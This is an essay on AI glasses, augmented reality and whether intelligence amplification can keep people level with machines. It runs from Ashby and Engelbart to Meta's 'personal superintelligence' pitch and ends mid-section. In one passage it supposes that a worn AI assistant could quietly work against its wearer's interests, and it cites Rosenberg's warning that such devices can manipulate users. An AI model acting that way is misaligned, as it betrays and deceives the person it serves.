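# Augmented reality, AI glasses and whether amplified humans could keep up with machines

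## What intelligence amplification is and how AI glasses work

Augmented reality (AR) adds computer-generated images or sounds to what a person sees or hears of the real world and aligns them with it, so that an arrow drawn on a valve stays on the valve when the person's head turns. Intelligence amplification (IA) is the use of technology to extend what a person can think through and do, rather than to build a machine that does the thinking alone. AI glasses are eyewear with a camera, a microphone and an AI assistant. Some have a display in the lens, and others have only a speaker near the ear. An overlay is any information the device adds to what the wearer sees or hears.

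Augmented reality (AR) and intelligence amplification (IA) have separate histories, but both are part of the hope that glasses might help people keep up with increasingly capable machines, as Alvin Dmello argued in The Conversation in October 2015. How reasonable that hope is depends on what the hardware can do and on what it means to amplify someone's intelligence, which people were arguing about decades before anyone could wear a computer.

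Virtual reality replaces the surroundings with a synthetic environment, whereas AR leaves them visible. In *Engineered to Redefine Reality*, a 2026 feature for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Apte reserves "mixed reality" for systems whose virtual objects also interact with the physical space, and uses "extended reality" (XR) as the umbrella term for all of these.

### The idea of an intelligence amplifier

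The idea of an intelligence amplifier came from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) compared the thinker of his day with a workman who has power tools. The workman's muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower and his tools about a thousand, a ratio of ten thousand to one. By this analogy, an amplifier with the same ratio would let a person of average IQ bring an IQ of a million to a problem.

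The figure of a million is rhetorical, but Ashby had a definite mechanism in mind. He held that intelligence is the power to select. Random processes will eventually produce every possible answer, so the hard part is picking the right one. He then showed how a small selection can set off a larger one. A man who needs a plumber knows only two, Brown and Green, and chooses Green. That is a choice of one from two, or one bit. His one-bit choice then leads his secretary to pick Green's number out of the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000).

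Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives a more everyday example. Someone who keeps a water bath at a fixed temperature by correcting it up or down 100 times a day for a year makes 36,500 one-bit choices. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, and the thermostat then makes those corrections automatically, the selection is amplified about 36 times. In such an amplifier, the input only controls the flow from a large reservoir, which does the work. A crane driver's arm, for example, contributes nothing to lifting a locomotive. Ashby thought the crane's designer would be right to deny that any amplification happens, and that the man on the quay would also be right to insist that it does.

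Like the crane driver, a wearer of AI glasses may achieve much more without contributing more. Ashby's amplifier also needs the person only at the start. His imagined machine for economic problems would take a goal, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, and search for an arrangement that meets it without further input from the designer. The homeostat, a device he had already built, did this on a small scale. It drew on a stock of about 300,000 random combinations of settings until its four needles came to rest at their central positions, and Ashby had not foreseen which combination would work. Much of this would now be called artificial intelligence.

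*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that people would set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work in between. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who moved into computing, took the term from biology, where symbiosis means two unlike organisms living in close dependence, like the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. His evidence that this division of work would help was a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, for instance by plotting graphs or converting other people's measurements to a common form. He admitted that this was a sample of one.

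Licklider also described an arrangement he did not want. In some large automated systems of the 1950s, human operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". A technician with AI glasses could be a partner in Licklider's sense or could merely do the physical work that the system cannot, depending on the device.

His argument, one of the best known for human-machine partnership, treats the partnership as temporary. Wishing to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he placed symbiosis in "a fairly long interim" before that. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though the 15 "may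 be 10 or 500". He also noticed the mismatch in speed. A computer of 1960 was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so he proposed sharing it among many users. This dealt with the expense but did not make the person any faster.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at Stanford Research Institute, gave IA roughly the meaning it has today. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) defines the aim as increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, and excludes "isolated clever tricks" that help only in particular situations. Engelbart's example is an architect who works at a screen three feet across with a computer called the clerk. The architect cuts an excavation into a hillside on the screen, adds walls, and shifts the whole structure about five feet. The clerk calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6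 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

Engelbart credited the term intelligence amplification to Ashby and at first rejected it, because his group did not plan to make anyone more intelligent. He later accepted it, provided that the extra intelligence was attributed to a whole system, made up of a person and the language, artifacts and methods that person is trained to use. To show how much a simple artifact matters, his group tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and Engelbart asked how record-keeping, and with it commerce and government, would have developed if people had never had anything better.

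If he is right about where the amplified intelligence sits, the wearer loses it when the glasses come off. Anyone making a claim about AI glasses therefore needs to specify whether it concerns assisted performance (how well a person does with the device on) or unaided performance (how well the same person does without it). Engelbart promised only better assisted performance.

Steve Mann began building computers to wear on the head and body around 1980. In the 1990s, he, Thad Starner and Bradley Rhodes wore such computers in daily life at the MIT Media Lab. Starner later worked on Google Glass. Rhodes's program, the Remembrance Agent, compared whatever the wearer was typing or reading with old notes and e-mails, and displayed the most relevant ones without being asked. AI glasses do something similar with camera images instead of typed text.

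### The working loop

*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 research papers and identifies smart glasses by five characteristics. The frame should look and feel like ordinary spectacles, suit everyday public use and carry sensors. The glasses should have computing on board or a link to a phone, a PC or the cloud (remote servers reached over a network). They should also let the wearer keep seeing the surroundings, but they don't need a display.

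The survey treats energy and latency, the delay between an event and the device's response, as constraints on everything the glasses do. These constraints come mostly from the glasses' size. A light frame has room for only a small battery and has little surface from which to shed heat. A one-watt-hour battery, for example, runs a one-watt load for an hour, and nearly all of that energy becomes heat beside the wearer's temple. Designers can reduce this heat by moving computation off the frame, but doing so adds delay. A phone has a bigger battery and connects over a short radio link. A cloud server can run the largest models, but using one requires a network connection and adds a round trip to the server.

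Suppose a technician is standing in front of a water pump that has started to rattle as though gravel were going through it. As in other uses, the loop begins with sensing, which has to happen on the frame. A camera records the pump and its gauges, microphones pick up the rattle, and motion sensors track the technician's head. Some glasses also have eye trackers. Continuous video would quickly drain a small battery, warm the frame and record bystanders, so a device may keep its camera off until the wearer presses a button or speaks a wake word. The glasses then miss whatever happened beforehand, which might include the moment the noise began. Sensing can also introduce errors, since glare can hide a gauge needle and the rattle can drown out the technician's question.

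Software then has to work out what kind of pump this is, which of the plant's pumps it is, what the inlet gauge reads and what the noise resembles. Small models can do simple jobs, such as reading a label, on the frame or the phone. Broader recognition arrived with multimodal large language models, which accept live video and audio as well as text. The AR engineer Louis Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, dates their wide deployment to 2024. Models of that size generally run in the cloud, so the device must compress the images, send them and wait for a reply. Sending them also uses battery power. In a basement with no signal, the system either stops or falls back on a weaker model nearby. The errors to worry about are plausible ones, such as confusing two identical pumps that stand side by side. The software would then identify the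 make correctly but consult the wrong pump's history.

Apte describes XanderGlasses, which show people with hearing loss a transcript of what others are saying. The microphones, speech-to-text model and display are all on the frame, and the glasses work without the cloud or any internet connection. Alex Westner, who co-founded the company, told Apte that wearing them is "like having a low-end smartphone on your head". But captioning is a single, well-defined task, and diagnosing a pump from sight and sound takes much more knowledge and more computing.

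Once the system has recognised the scene, it retrieves or generates an answer. It can retrieve the pump's manual and service record from a database, or a language model can compose a reply from those documents, its training, or both. For this pump, low inlet pressure together with a gravelly noise suggests cavitation, in which bubbles of vapour form where the water pressure drops too far, then collapse and damage the metal. A blocked strainer on the inlet side is a common cause. Retrieval can fetch an outdated manual, while generation can produce a fluent instruction that appears in no manual, which is harder to notice. Most of the heat at this stage is produced in a data centre rather than in the glasses, but the wearer has to wait for the answer. Language models produce text piece by piece, so longer answers take more time.

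A complete answer might run to a dozen lines, and the technician may be halfway up a ladder. The glasses should probably show one line now ("Low inlet pressure: check strainer") and the rest once the technician is down. To time this well, they must keep sensing what the wearer is doing, which again drains the battery. The frame or phone should handle the timing, because a decision from a distant server would be out of date by the time it arrived. The best moment to show the answer may also be later than the earliest possible one. A bad choice can interrupt a delicate movement or cut an essential instruction, such as shutting the pump down before opening anything. Gao and colleagues list unprompted help that stays under human control among the directions that still need research.

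Some overlays are harder to present than others. A spoken sentence needs only a small speaker, although it may be useless in a noisy pump room. Text needs a projector and optics. Westner says the recent arrival of small, efficient projectors made it possible to build glasses that people are willing to be seen in, and his own glasses show text about three feet in front of the wearer. An arrow that stays pointed at the strainer is the hardest to present, because the device must track the wearer's head continuously and redraw the image each time the head moves.

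Alignment also makes delay visible. The image lags by an angle equal to the head's turning speed multiplied by the delay. If the technician's head turns at 100 degrees a second and the image is 50 milliseconds late, the arrow is 5 degrees off. At a distance of one metre that is almost nine centimetres, enough to put it on the neighbouring valve. A device can reduce the error by predicting where the head is going, but sending every head movement to the cloud and back would take too long, so tracking and drawing have to happen on the head or very close to it. Text fixed in a corner of the lens doesn't have this problem.

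In the last step, the technician says "next", taps the frame, or simply does the work, which is to stop the pump, close the valves on either side, open the strainer and pull out a wad of leaves. Microphones, touch sensors and the camera pick up the response. After the pump restarts, the inlet gauge recovers and the loop begins again with new data. Voice commands fail in noise, and a misheard word can lead the system to log a step that nobody has carried out. Apte reports that in January 2026 Apple bought Q.ai, a startup whose software interprets tiny facial movements and near-silent speech, which might work better in a noisy pump room. Better chips will shorten most of the machine's share of the loop, but not the time the technician takes to walk to the valve.

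Errors accumulate across these steps. Suppose that sensing, recognition, retrieval and the choice of what to show are each right 95 per cent of the time, independently of one another. All four are then right in 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, of cases, so nearly one overlay in five rests on at least one mistake. The technician sees only the finished line of text, which looks the same whether it is right or wrong, and can check it only against what they already know about pumps. Elizabeth Hyman, who heads the trade group XR Association, told Apte that the devices still need to be lighter, run longer on a charge and stay comfortable despite the heat.

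### Annotating a view and altering the perceived world

A line of text in the corner of a lens and an arrow that stays on a strainer differ in engineering difficulty, but Rosenberg also distinguishes displays by how the wearer experiences them. He argues that smart glasses annotate the wearer's field of view, while what he calls true AR, which Apte would call mixed reality, changes what the wearer perceives as part of the surroundings, because the brain combines real and virtual things into one model of the place. Under the usual, wider definition, an aligned arrow counts as AR even if the wearer doesn't experience it as an object in the room.

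The difference comes from distal attribution, the process by which the brain places a sensation out in the world. Rosenberg's example is a hiker whose walking stick lands in mud one step ahead. The hiker feels soft ground there and adjusts the next stride, although the nerve signals came from the hand, where the stick pressed against it. The brain could have concluded that the stick had gone soft, but it assigned the softness to the ground at the far end. By contrast, when a film playing on a wall shows people in what looks like the next room, few viewers will believe that the scene extends into the wall.

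Rosenberg worked out conditions for distal attribution in AR using the Virtual Fixtures platform, an early system at the US Air Force Research Laboratory between 1991 and 1994. Virtual objects must line up with real ones in three dimensions, people must be able to handle both naturally, virtual and real objects must interact convincingly, and what the user perceives through different senses must be synchronized. For example, the illusion breaks if a virtual book sinks into a real desk. It also breaks if the software stops the book at the surface while the user's hand keeps moving down, because what the user sees conflicts with what their hand feels. A brief jolt of touch at the moment of contact can hide this conflict. Picture quality matters less than one might expect. A dark room with barely visible furniture feels as real to the person in it as a bright one, though it would stop feeling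 real if their leg passed through a table.

The same research found that a relative delay as low as 70 milliseconds among sight, sound and touch could keep people from accepting a virtual object as part of their real surroundings. The figure refers to one sense arriving later than another, such as feeling a bump in the hand after seeing the contact, not to the device's total lag. A system that delayed all the senses equally would avoid this problem but could still fail, because the scene would trail behind the wearer's movements, and Rosenberg also requires a natural, predictable relation between what people do and what they then perceive.

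AI glasses with aligned images therefore have two different deadlines. Advice about a strainer can arrive three seconds late and still be useful, but a virtual strainer cover that the technician is supposed to grasp has to follow the movements of the hand and eye continuously. A cloud server can't help much with that.

Rosenberg counts the Apple Vision Pro and the Meta Quest 3 as true AR. Both headsets cover the eyes and show live video of the room, and their sensors map its surfaces so that virtual objects can rest on them. He classes today's smart glasses as annotating devices, which fits the glasses on sale. The standard Ray-Ban Meta glasses have no display and add a voice, XanderGlasses add captions, and Meta's Ray-Ban Display, released in September 2025, adds a small screen in one lens that moves with the head. Microsoft's HoloLens, the headset in Dmello's article, did anchor its images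 to the room, and Gao and colleagues class it with the Magic Leap headset as an AR research platform.

Rosenberg's case for the two consumer headsets is based on their sensors, chips and tracking, not on an experiment that measured distal attribution in their wearers. The boundary is therefore better established in theory than for any given product. Still, the pattern is fairly clear. The devices that can alter a person's perceived surroundings are bulky headsets, while those light enough to wear all day mostly annotate. The distinction hardly matters for the pump, since one correct line of text would have led the technician to the leaves.

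### What "comparable to machines" can mean

Keeping people comparable to machines can mean that people get equal results on tasks, improve at an equal rate, or keep the final say. Evidence that such devices could help people achieve one of these may not be evidence that they could help with another.

Equal results are the easiest to test. A researcher could give the same hundred faulty pumps to a technician wearing AI glasses and to an AI system working alone, then compare how many each diagnoses correctly and how long each takes. This test measures the technician's assisted performance, and the glasses may run the same model that is working alone. If they do, the technician can equal the AI just by not making its results worse, so the more interesting question is whether the technician improves them.

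A person who matches a machine this year may trail it next year unless people with glasses improve as fast as machines do. Engelbart was hopeful about this because he expected each new tool to lead to improvements throughout a person's way of working. He saw no reason why the gains should not rival those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats. But while new AI models can reach the glasses as soon as they reach anything else, the wearer's hands and reading speed stay much the same.

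The technician keeps the final say by having the authority to decide whether to stop the pump and open it, even if the system diagnoses faults faster and more accurately. An employer or a law can grant this authority, so people may keep it long after they can no longer match the system's results. But the right to refuse a recommendation is of little use to a technician who doesn't know enough to tell a good recommendation from a bad one without the system's help. Licklider assumed that people would set the goals, but added "at least in the early years".

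## The case that AI glasses can keep people level with machines

Dmello (2015), in *Intelligence amplification will make us as smart as the machines*, did not think that people had any catching up to do yet. AI, he wrote, was "far behind the intelligence possessed by any individual human". He allowed that this might change, and argued that devices such as HoloLens gave people a reason to worry less if it did. His article is short and informal, and its argument comes to six steps:

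1. IA builds on human intelligence, which evolved over millions of years, while AI tries to build intelligence from scratch.
2. Tools have amplified intelligence before. Writing let people draw on more knowledge than one memory can hold, and builders who once relied on trial and error now have survey instruments and accurate software.
3. An AR headset with AI brings this kind of help faster than earlier tools did, through a seamless interface.
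4. A person who wears one may therefore think at a superhuman level before long.
5. The fear of superintelligent AI depends on a clear distinction between the AI and us.
6. IA blurs that distinction, and with it the possibility of a conflict.

Humans did have an evolutionary head start. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had made much the same point in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought IA was a far easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". But that head start doesn't show that humans will stay ahead. Engineers can copy a trained model onto thousands of computers or train a bigger one next year, neither of which is possible with a brain. Language models also learn from enormous quantities of human writing, so the AI that now runs on glasses did not have to start from nothing.

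The history of writing is better evidence. It shows that outside aids can greatly raise what people achieve, as Engelbart argued with his pencil and brick. But it can't show that aids keep people level with a competitor, because books can't do the work on their own. A library can help an engineer design a bridge, but the AI in a pair of glasses might design one without the engineer.

The argument about safety is weaker. Someone who wears a capable assistant all day may well lose track of which ideas were their own, but the assistant could still work against their interests without their noticing. The blurring also happens only between a wearer and the system they wear. An AI that runs a factory or a weapon without using anyone's glasses remains as separate from people as before. Vinge took much less comfort from IA. He listed human-computer interfaces among the ways superhuman intelligence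 might arrive, and he expected the human era to end shortly after it did.

### What the 2015 HoloLens could do

Dmello described HoloLens as a headset that lays 3D images over what the wearer sees and uses AI to generate information relevant to the wearer's situation. He was right about the images, since HoloLens mapped the surfaces of a room, followed the wearer's head and held a virtual object in place on a real table. But the images covered only part of the view. HoloLens had glass lenses, and according to UploadVR's *Zuckerberg* (2025), AR glasses with such lenses are likely to fall short of the 70-degree field of view of Orion, a prototype Meta showed in 2024.

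He overstated what the AI could do. The headset recognised surfaces, a few hand gestures and spoken commands, but it had no general ability to interpret what was happening in a street or an operating theatre. According to Rosenberg, the multimodal models that can attempt this came into wide use only in 2024. The HoloLens was also unavailable when the article appeared, since Microsoft first shipped it, to developers, in March 2016.

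His two examples require different things from a device. In one, a police officer calls up a suspect's record, learns whether the suspect is likely to be dangerous, and sees which routes the suspect may take in a pursuit. In the other, a surgeon who might already rehearse a difficult operation on a 3D-printed model studies a projected one instead. HoloLens was a sensible choice for the surgeon, who needs a good three-dimensional display and no AI. The officer needs a correct identification, an up-to-date database and a reliable prediction of what the suspect will do, and the headset came with none of these. A line of text would be enough to show the officer this information, so AR is hardly necessary.

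Dmello concluded that the information would make the officer more "intelligent". Dmello's quotation marks are apt, because the gain is in assisted performance. The officer would know more while the display stayed on, and would decide better if the information was right. Neither example includes a machine that does the job alone, so both show people outdoing their unaided colleagues but don't show whether they could equal an AI.

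### Humanistic intelligence

Steve Mann had by then spent decades working on a closer union of person and computer, which he called humanistic intelligence. Mann (1997) wrote in *Humanistic Intelligence* that the goal was for people to "become" intelligent through prostheses of a sort, rather than be replaced or disenfranchised by intelligent machines. He wanted "smart people" at a time when other engineers were designing smart rooms, floors and toilets. An early account in the archive of Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology, describes the first goal of humanistic intelligence as closely related to intelligence amplification. The help can also come from another person, who typically supplied information over a wireless link in the original application, a system for assisting photographers.

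One of Mann's devices shows what he had in mind more clearly than the slogans do. He built a radar into his clothing and connected it to vibrating pads on his body so that he could feel people approaching from behind. The pressure was faint at 20 or 30 metres, stronger at 10 metres, and hard to ignore within stabbing distance. Somebody coming up on his left seemed to press on the left side of his back. The radar let him perceive more without giving him advice, and he decided what to do, much as he would have on hearing footsteps. By contrast, a technician who reads "check strainer" on a lens has to decide whether to believe a conclusion that someone or something else has reached.

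Mann (2001), in *Wearable Computing*, regarded the computer as a second brain that uses the wearer's mind and body as a peripheral, just as the wearer uses the computer. He wanted the device to be always ready, to leave the wearer free to do other things, and to keep its workings continuously visible. He also wanted the wearer to be able to take over at any time, even from an automated process. For example, if someone accidentally presses Enter and a program starts to open all 50 highlighted documents, a halt button should let them stop it.

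Mann was more patient than Dmello about the seamless interface. Some of his devices began to behave like extensions of his mind and body only after years of use, and he compared this to the time a child takes to learn to use its hands. If that is typical, a new model every year could hinder wearers as well as help them, since they would have to repeat some of the practice.

Mann wrote the fullest definition of humanistic intelligence with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. According to the definition, quoted in *Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance (seeing sight itself)* (Mann, 2016), humanistic intelligence arises when a person is in the feedback loop of a computational process and the two are "inextricably intertwined". The three predict that when a wearable computer of this kind becomes as intelligent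 as the biological brain, "something much more powerful emerges from this synergy", creating superhuman intelligence within a single "cyborg" being.

The definition includes this synergy without giving an argument for it. It might arise because people and machines make different mistakes. Suppose a technician and an AI each misdiagnose 20 pumps in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only four, so a pair that could always tell which partner was right would diagnose 96 correctly. If both are wrong about the same 20, the pair will gain nothing. The prediction also covers only the moment when the computer matches the brain. Computers would presumably keep improving after that, making it harder to say what the biological half contributes.

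Mann adds that the human must be able to sense the machine, just as the machine senses the human. Today's AI glasses may struggle to meet this condition. To show what happens when it isn't met, he built a light switch that waits a random three to five seconds before it responds and fails to register about one press in ten. People press it, see nothing happen, and press again, which turns the light off before it has come on. He calls such systems machines of malice. An assistant that takes several seconds to reply from a distant server, and doesn't show where its answer came from, has some of the same faults.

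Mann's ideas bear on keeping people comparable to machines in different ways. His halt button gives the wearer the final say, whether or not the wearer is the better thinker. According to University of Toronto Engineering, he would rather have a bus driven by a human with a brain implant that sharpens attention than a world in which only a computer knows how to drive. The prediction he made with Kurzweil and Minsky is about results, and it goes beyond people equalling machines.

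Kurzweil, on his own, has gone well beyond AI glasses and argued that people can match highly intelligent machines only by merging with them. In *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, a review of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Sarosiek finds the book overly idealistic and thinks it neglects the ethical and social dilemmas that such a change would bring.

Rosenberg uses the phrase "augmented mentality" for the abilities a person gains from wearable AI that shares their surroundings and offers help suited to them. His claim is about what people can do with the device's help. He also warns that the same device can manipulate its wearer. In a 2017 TEDx talk, he discussed the dangers of superintelligence and recommended a "collective superintelligence" as a safer path, which would come from connecting people to one another.

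### Personal superintelligence

The most prominent version of the case now comes from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, he proposed that everyone should have a superintelligence of their own to help them achieve their goals, create things, be better friends and become the people they aspire to be. He wrote that devices such as glasses that see what the wearer sees and hear what the wearer hears would "become our primary computing devices". He contrasted this with the approach of others in the industry who, he wrote, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work and leave humanity to live on "a dole of its output".

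On Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), held the same day, Zuckerberg defined superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". By that definition, nobody will equal it, even with AI glasses. He instead offers people the power to direct it towards what they value, which amounts to keeping the final say. Such an arrangement can make sense, since a patient decides whether to have an operation even though the surgeon knows more about medicine. But the patient can ask for a second opinion, and can usually tell afterwards whether the pain has gone. Someone directing a system that surpasses them in every way, including in its knowledge of them, would need a comparable way to check that it was doing what they wanted.

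Zuckerberg made his best-known remark at the end of the call, when an analyst asked whether glasses would replace smartphones. He said that he wears contact lenses and would be at a cognitive disadvantage without them. He thought that in future, people without AI glasses "or some way to interact with AI" would probably be at a "pretty significant cognitive disadvantage compared to other people" they work or compete with. The phrase "some way to interact with AI" also covers phones. According to The Decoder's *Zuckerberg predicts that not wearing AI glasses in the future will put...*, he left that phrase out when he spoke to the news outlet The Information, and said that anyone without AI glasses would "basically" be at a disadvantage.

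Both versions of Zuckerberg's remark compare people with other people. Suppose two technicians each diagnose 70 out of 100 faulty pumps correctly, and AI glasses raise that score to 85. If only one of them has the glasses, the other is 15 pumps behind, as Zuckerberg says. If the AI working alone gets 95, or even all 100, both technicians are behind the machine and his remark is still true. The remark therefore supports none of the three readings of "comparable to machines", although many people would find it a good reason to buy the glasses.

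The comparison with contact lenses is also weaker than it sounds. Lenses help a short-sighted person read a road sign no matter how many other people wear them. AI glasses might help in this way too, for example by translating the sign. But any advantage they give a worker over colleagues disappears once the colleagues have also paid for the glasses.

Meta sells these glasses. *Mark Zuckerberg takes business calls on a jet ski* (Lake, 2026) gives prices from $379 for the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta to $799 for the model with a display. In 2025 Meta also bought a 3 per cent stake in EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban, for €3 billion, UploadVR reports. Reality Labs, the division that makes the glasses, took in $370 million in the second quarter of 2025 and lost $4.5 billion, according to Meta, and Lake puts its loss for the whole year at $19.2 billion. Fortune (2025) described Zuckerberg's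 view of the next phase of computing as helping people "connect, create, and wear Meta hardware". He may still be right, but his forecast needs support from somebody with less at stake. He presented it on the call as a personal opinion, with no measurements.

Meta has continued to make the same argument in 2026. In January, Derya Matras, a Meta vice president, said at Davos that AI would amplify people's capabilities rather than replace people, according to Combs in *Meta says wearables are central to AI superintelligence*. She also said that glasses bring superintelligence closer because they capture what the wearer sees and hears and begin to interpret the surroundings. If she is right, people who wear the glasses to keep up with AI are also helping to improve it.

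In an interview that Lake reported in July 2026, Zuckerberg said that a future with "one big AI" for everyone would be "a bad future, no matter how good the AI is". He said he was as sure about glasses as he had once been that smartphones would replace flip phones, and he counted the nearly two billion people who already wear spectacles as a ready-made market. His objection is about who holds power, and a person could share it without expecting anyone to match a machine at anything. It is also somewhat at odds with Meta's plans, because billions of personal assistants could all run on one company's models in that company's data centres. Each assistant would then be personal because of what it knows about its user.

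Smaller companies make similar promises. Landymore's *Harvard Startup Says Its Smart Glasses Will Do “Vibe Thinking” for You* describes a startup called Halo, whose glasses are meant to record and transcribe all the wearer's conversations and supply facts during them. Halo says this will make the wearer "super intelligent". The glasses would give the wearer a better memory and a quick way to look things up, which is closer to what Rhodes's Remembrance Agent did in the 1990s than to superintelligence.

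### The argument that AI progress lifts the wearer

A stronger argument doesn't depend on cyborgs or on trusting Meta. Anyone who can consult the best AI can do at least what it does by following its advice, and can do more if they sometimes know better. Each advance in AI therefore improves what the wearer can do too, so no gap can open however fast the machines improve. Vinge came close to this argument when he noted that progress in AI would often have applications in intelligence amplification. In 1993, he thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the maximum score on any written intelligence test.

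This is the only version that supports an equal rate of improvement as well as equal results. Suppose a technician can correctly diagnose 70 of every 100 pumps unaided. If the AI diagnoses 80 this year and 95 next year, a technician who follows its advice also goes from 80 to 95, without learning anything new about pumps. The technician also seems to keep the final say, since no one has to take the advice.

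The argument rests on the principle that a perfect chooser never loses by having one more option. It is stronger for physical work, because an AI that correctly diagnoses a blocked strainer still can't pull the leaves out. The technician and the AI together can clear a blockage that the AI couldn't clear alone, at least until a robot can do it.

The argument requires access to the best AI, which a wearer may not have. A company may keep its strongest model for its own use or charge more than most people can pay, and the glasses may be out of signal. Even if the wearer has the same model as everyone else, the argument still assumes that they can recognise good advice, act on it in time, and lose nothing by being involved.

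Recognising good advice gets harder to do well enough as the AI improves, and a little algebra shows why. Let *m* be the share of cases in which the AI's advice is right. Let *a* be the share of right advice that the wearer mistakenly rejects in favour of a wrong answer, and *r* the share of wrong advice that the wearer catches and corrects. The wearer then gets the right result in a share of cases equal to

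*m*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *m*)*r*

and beats the AI only if (1 − *m*)*r* is greater than *ma*, that is, if the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers.

Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and the technician rejects 5 per cent of its good advice and corrects 30 per cent of its bad advice. The technician then scores 0.855 plus 0.03, or 88.5 per cent, which is much better than 70 per cent but slightly worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the technician would have to correct more than 45 per cent of the bad advice. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, someone who still rejects 5 per cent of its good advice will score lower than the AI even if they catch every one of its mistakes, because there are so few to catch.

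The technician can avoid this by accepting all of the AI's advice, and will then match the AI exactly. But then the AI is making all the decisions, and the technician has the final say only on paper. So a wearer who can't judge the advice can either match the AI or have a meaningful final say, but will find it difficult to do both. A wearer who judges the advice well can do both, and experiments are needed to find out how many people can judge it that well.

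The wearer has to read or hear the AI's advice before acting on it. That delay doesn't matter with a blocked strainer, but it is a serious problem wherever the AI working alone would act within a fraction of a second.

The easiest assumption to overlook is that the wearer loses nothing by being involved. Reading an overlay takes attention from something else. Dmello's police officer can't study a suspect's record and watch the suspect's hands at once. People who follow good advice for years may also get worse at noticing bad advice, so that *r* falls just as the AI's remaining mistakes become harder to spot. Employers also have to pay for the wearer's time, and one who could get the AI's answer for a few pence will want to know what the person adds. For now the technician can point to the leaves, but someone who reads the AI's answers aloud at a desk would find it harder to say what they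 add.

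## The case that the human becomes the slow part

A wearer adds time even when they contribute nothing to the AI's answer, and a better model does little to reduce that time. As machines get faster, the human therefore takes up a larger share of the total time, until anyone in a hurry has a reason to leave the human out. Licklider partly conceded this in 1960 when he called the human-computer partnership he proposed an interim stage.

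### Why enhancing people may be the harder route

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, considered several ways of raising human intelligence, including brain-computer interfaces, which connect electronics directly to the brain. His discussion of these interfaces is more relevant to whether glasses can keep people level with machines than his mention of spectacle frames fitted with cameras to record people's lives.

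Implanting electrodes risks infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, so a healthy person would want a large benefit. Bostrom doubted that implants would provide one, because people can already get most of what an implant might offer by looking at a screen. He put the retina's capacity at nearly 10 million bits a second, and the visual cortex is very good at interpreting them. The slow step comes after that, so a faster feed would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that make sense of the data, which are almost the whole brain. An upgrade on that scale would itself be a human-level AI, and engineers who could build one would not need to implant it in a person.

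Much of this is a good argument for AI glasses. They use the eye's existing connection to the brain and require no surgery, and the owner can replace them when a better pair comes out. But the slow step takes just as long whether the information comes through glasses or an implanted electrode.

Bostrom allowed that implants might do more than restore lost functions. In one experiment, a device in the hippocampus of rats raised their performance on a simple memory task above its normal level. He also thought that genetic selection could eventually produce people smarter than anyone who has yet lived, though he expected little effect on society before the middle of this century. He still concluded that "biological humans, even if enhanced, will be outclassed." He noted that transistors operate on a timescale ten million times shorter than neurons do. That comparison overstates the gap in thinking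 speed, because a large language model performs billions of operations to produce one word.

Vinge thought amplification would be easier than AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Yudkowsky (2008), an AI theorist, concluded nearly the opposite in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that the brain did not evolve to be modified, and that even a change in its chemical balance can trigger mental illness. He took the extreme case of scientists who scan a person's brain neuron by neuron, run it on a computer and then improve it. They would need more computing power than the brain has and a detailed understanding of how it works, and with those they could probably have built an AI already. In his analogy, building a Boeing 747 from scratch is hard, but easier than enlarging a living bird to the same size.

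Glasses don't change the brain, so the analogy doesn't fit them well. They are more like a seat on the plane. The bird travels as fast as the 747, and will go faster when a better one is built, but it isn't flying the plane.

Another of Yudkowsky's objections does apply to glasses. He was concerned with risks to human survival, and from that standpoint, making an average person somewhat cleverer gives humanity no new ability, because someone could already have taken the same problem to a brilliant person. But raising the average is what a water company with too few good technicians needs.

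Yudkowsky was not strongly confident that AI was the easier or safer route, and said he might change jobs if a better way to augment people turned up. He and Nate Soares are now more interested in augmentation. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their website If Anyone Builds It, presents smarter humans as one option for solving the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same site, argues that humans come "pre-aligned" because they share basic motivations and can usually follow one another's reasoning. It invites biotechnology researchers and investors to help. This enhancement is meant to make AI safe, which people could achieve without keeping pace with AI afterwards.

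### Ten bits a second

Bostrom's discussion of interfaces gives a rate for the eye but not for the slow step that follows. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, put that step at about 10 bits a second in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They used measurements from most of a century to calculate how many different actions a person could have taken in the time available. Ten bits are enough to pick one option from 1,024 (2¹⁰).

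Their main example is an advanced typist copying a handwritten manuscript at 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

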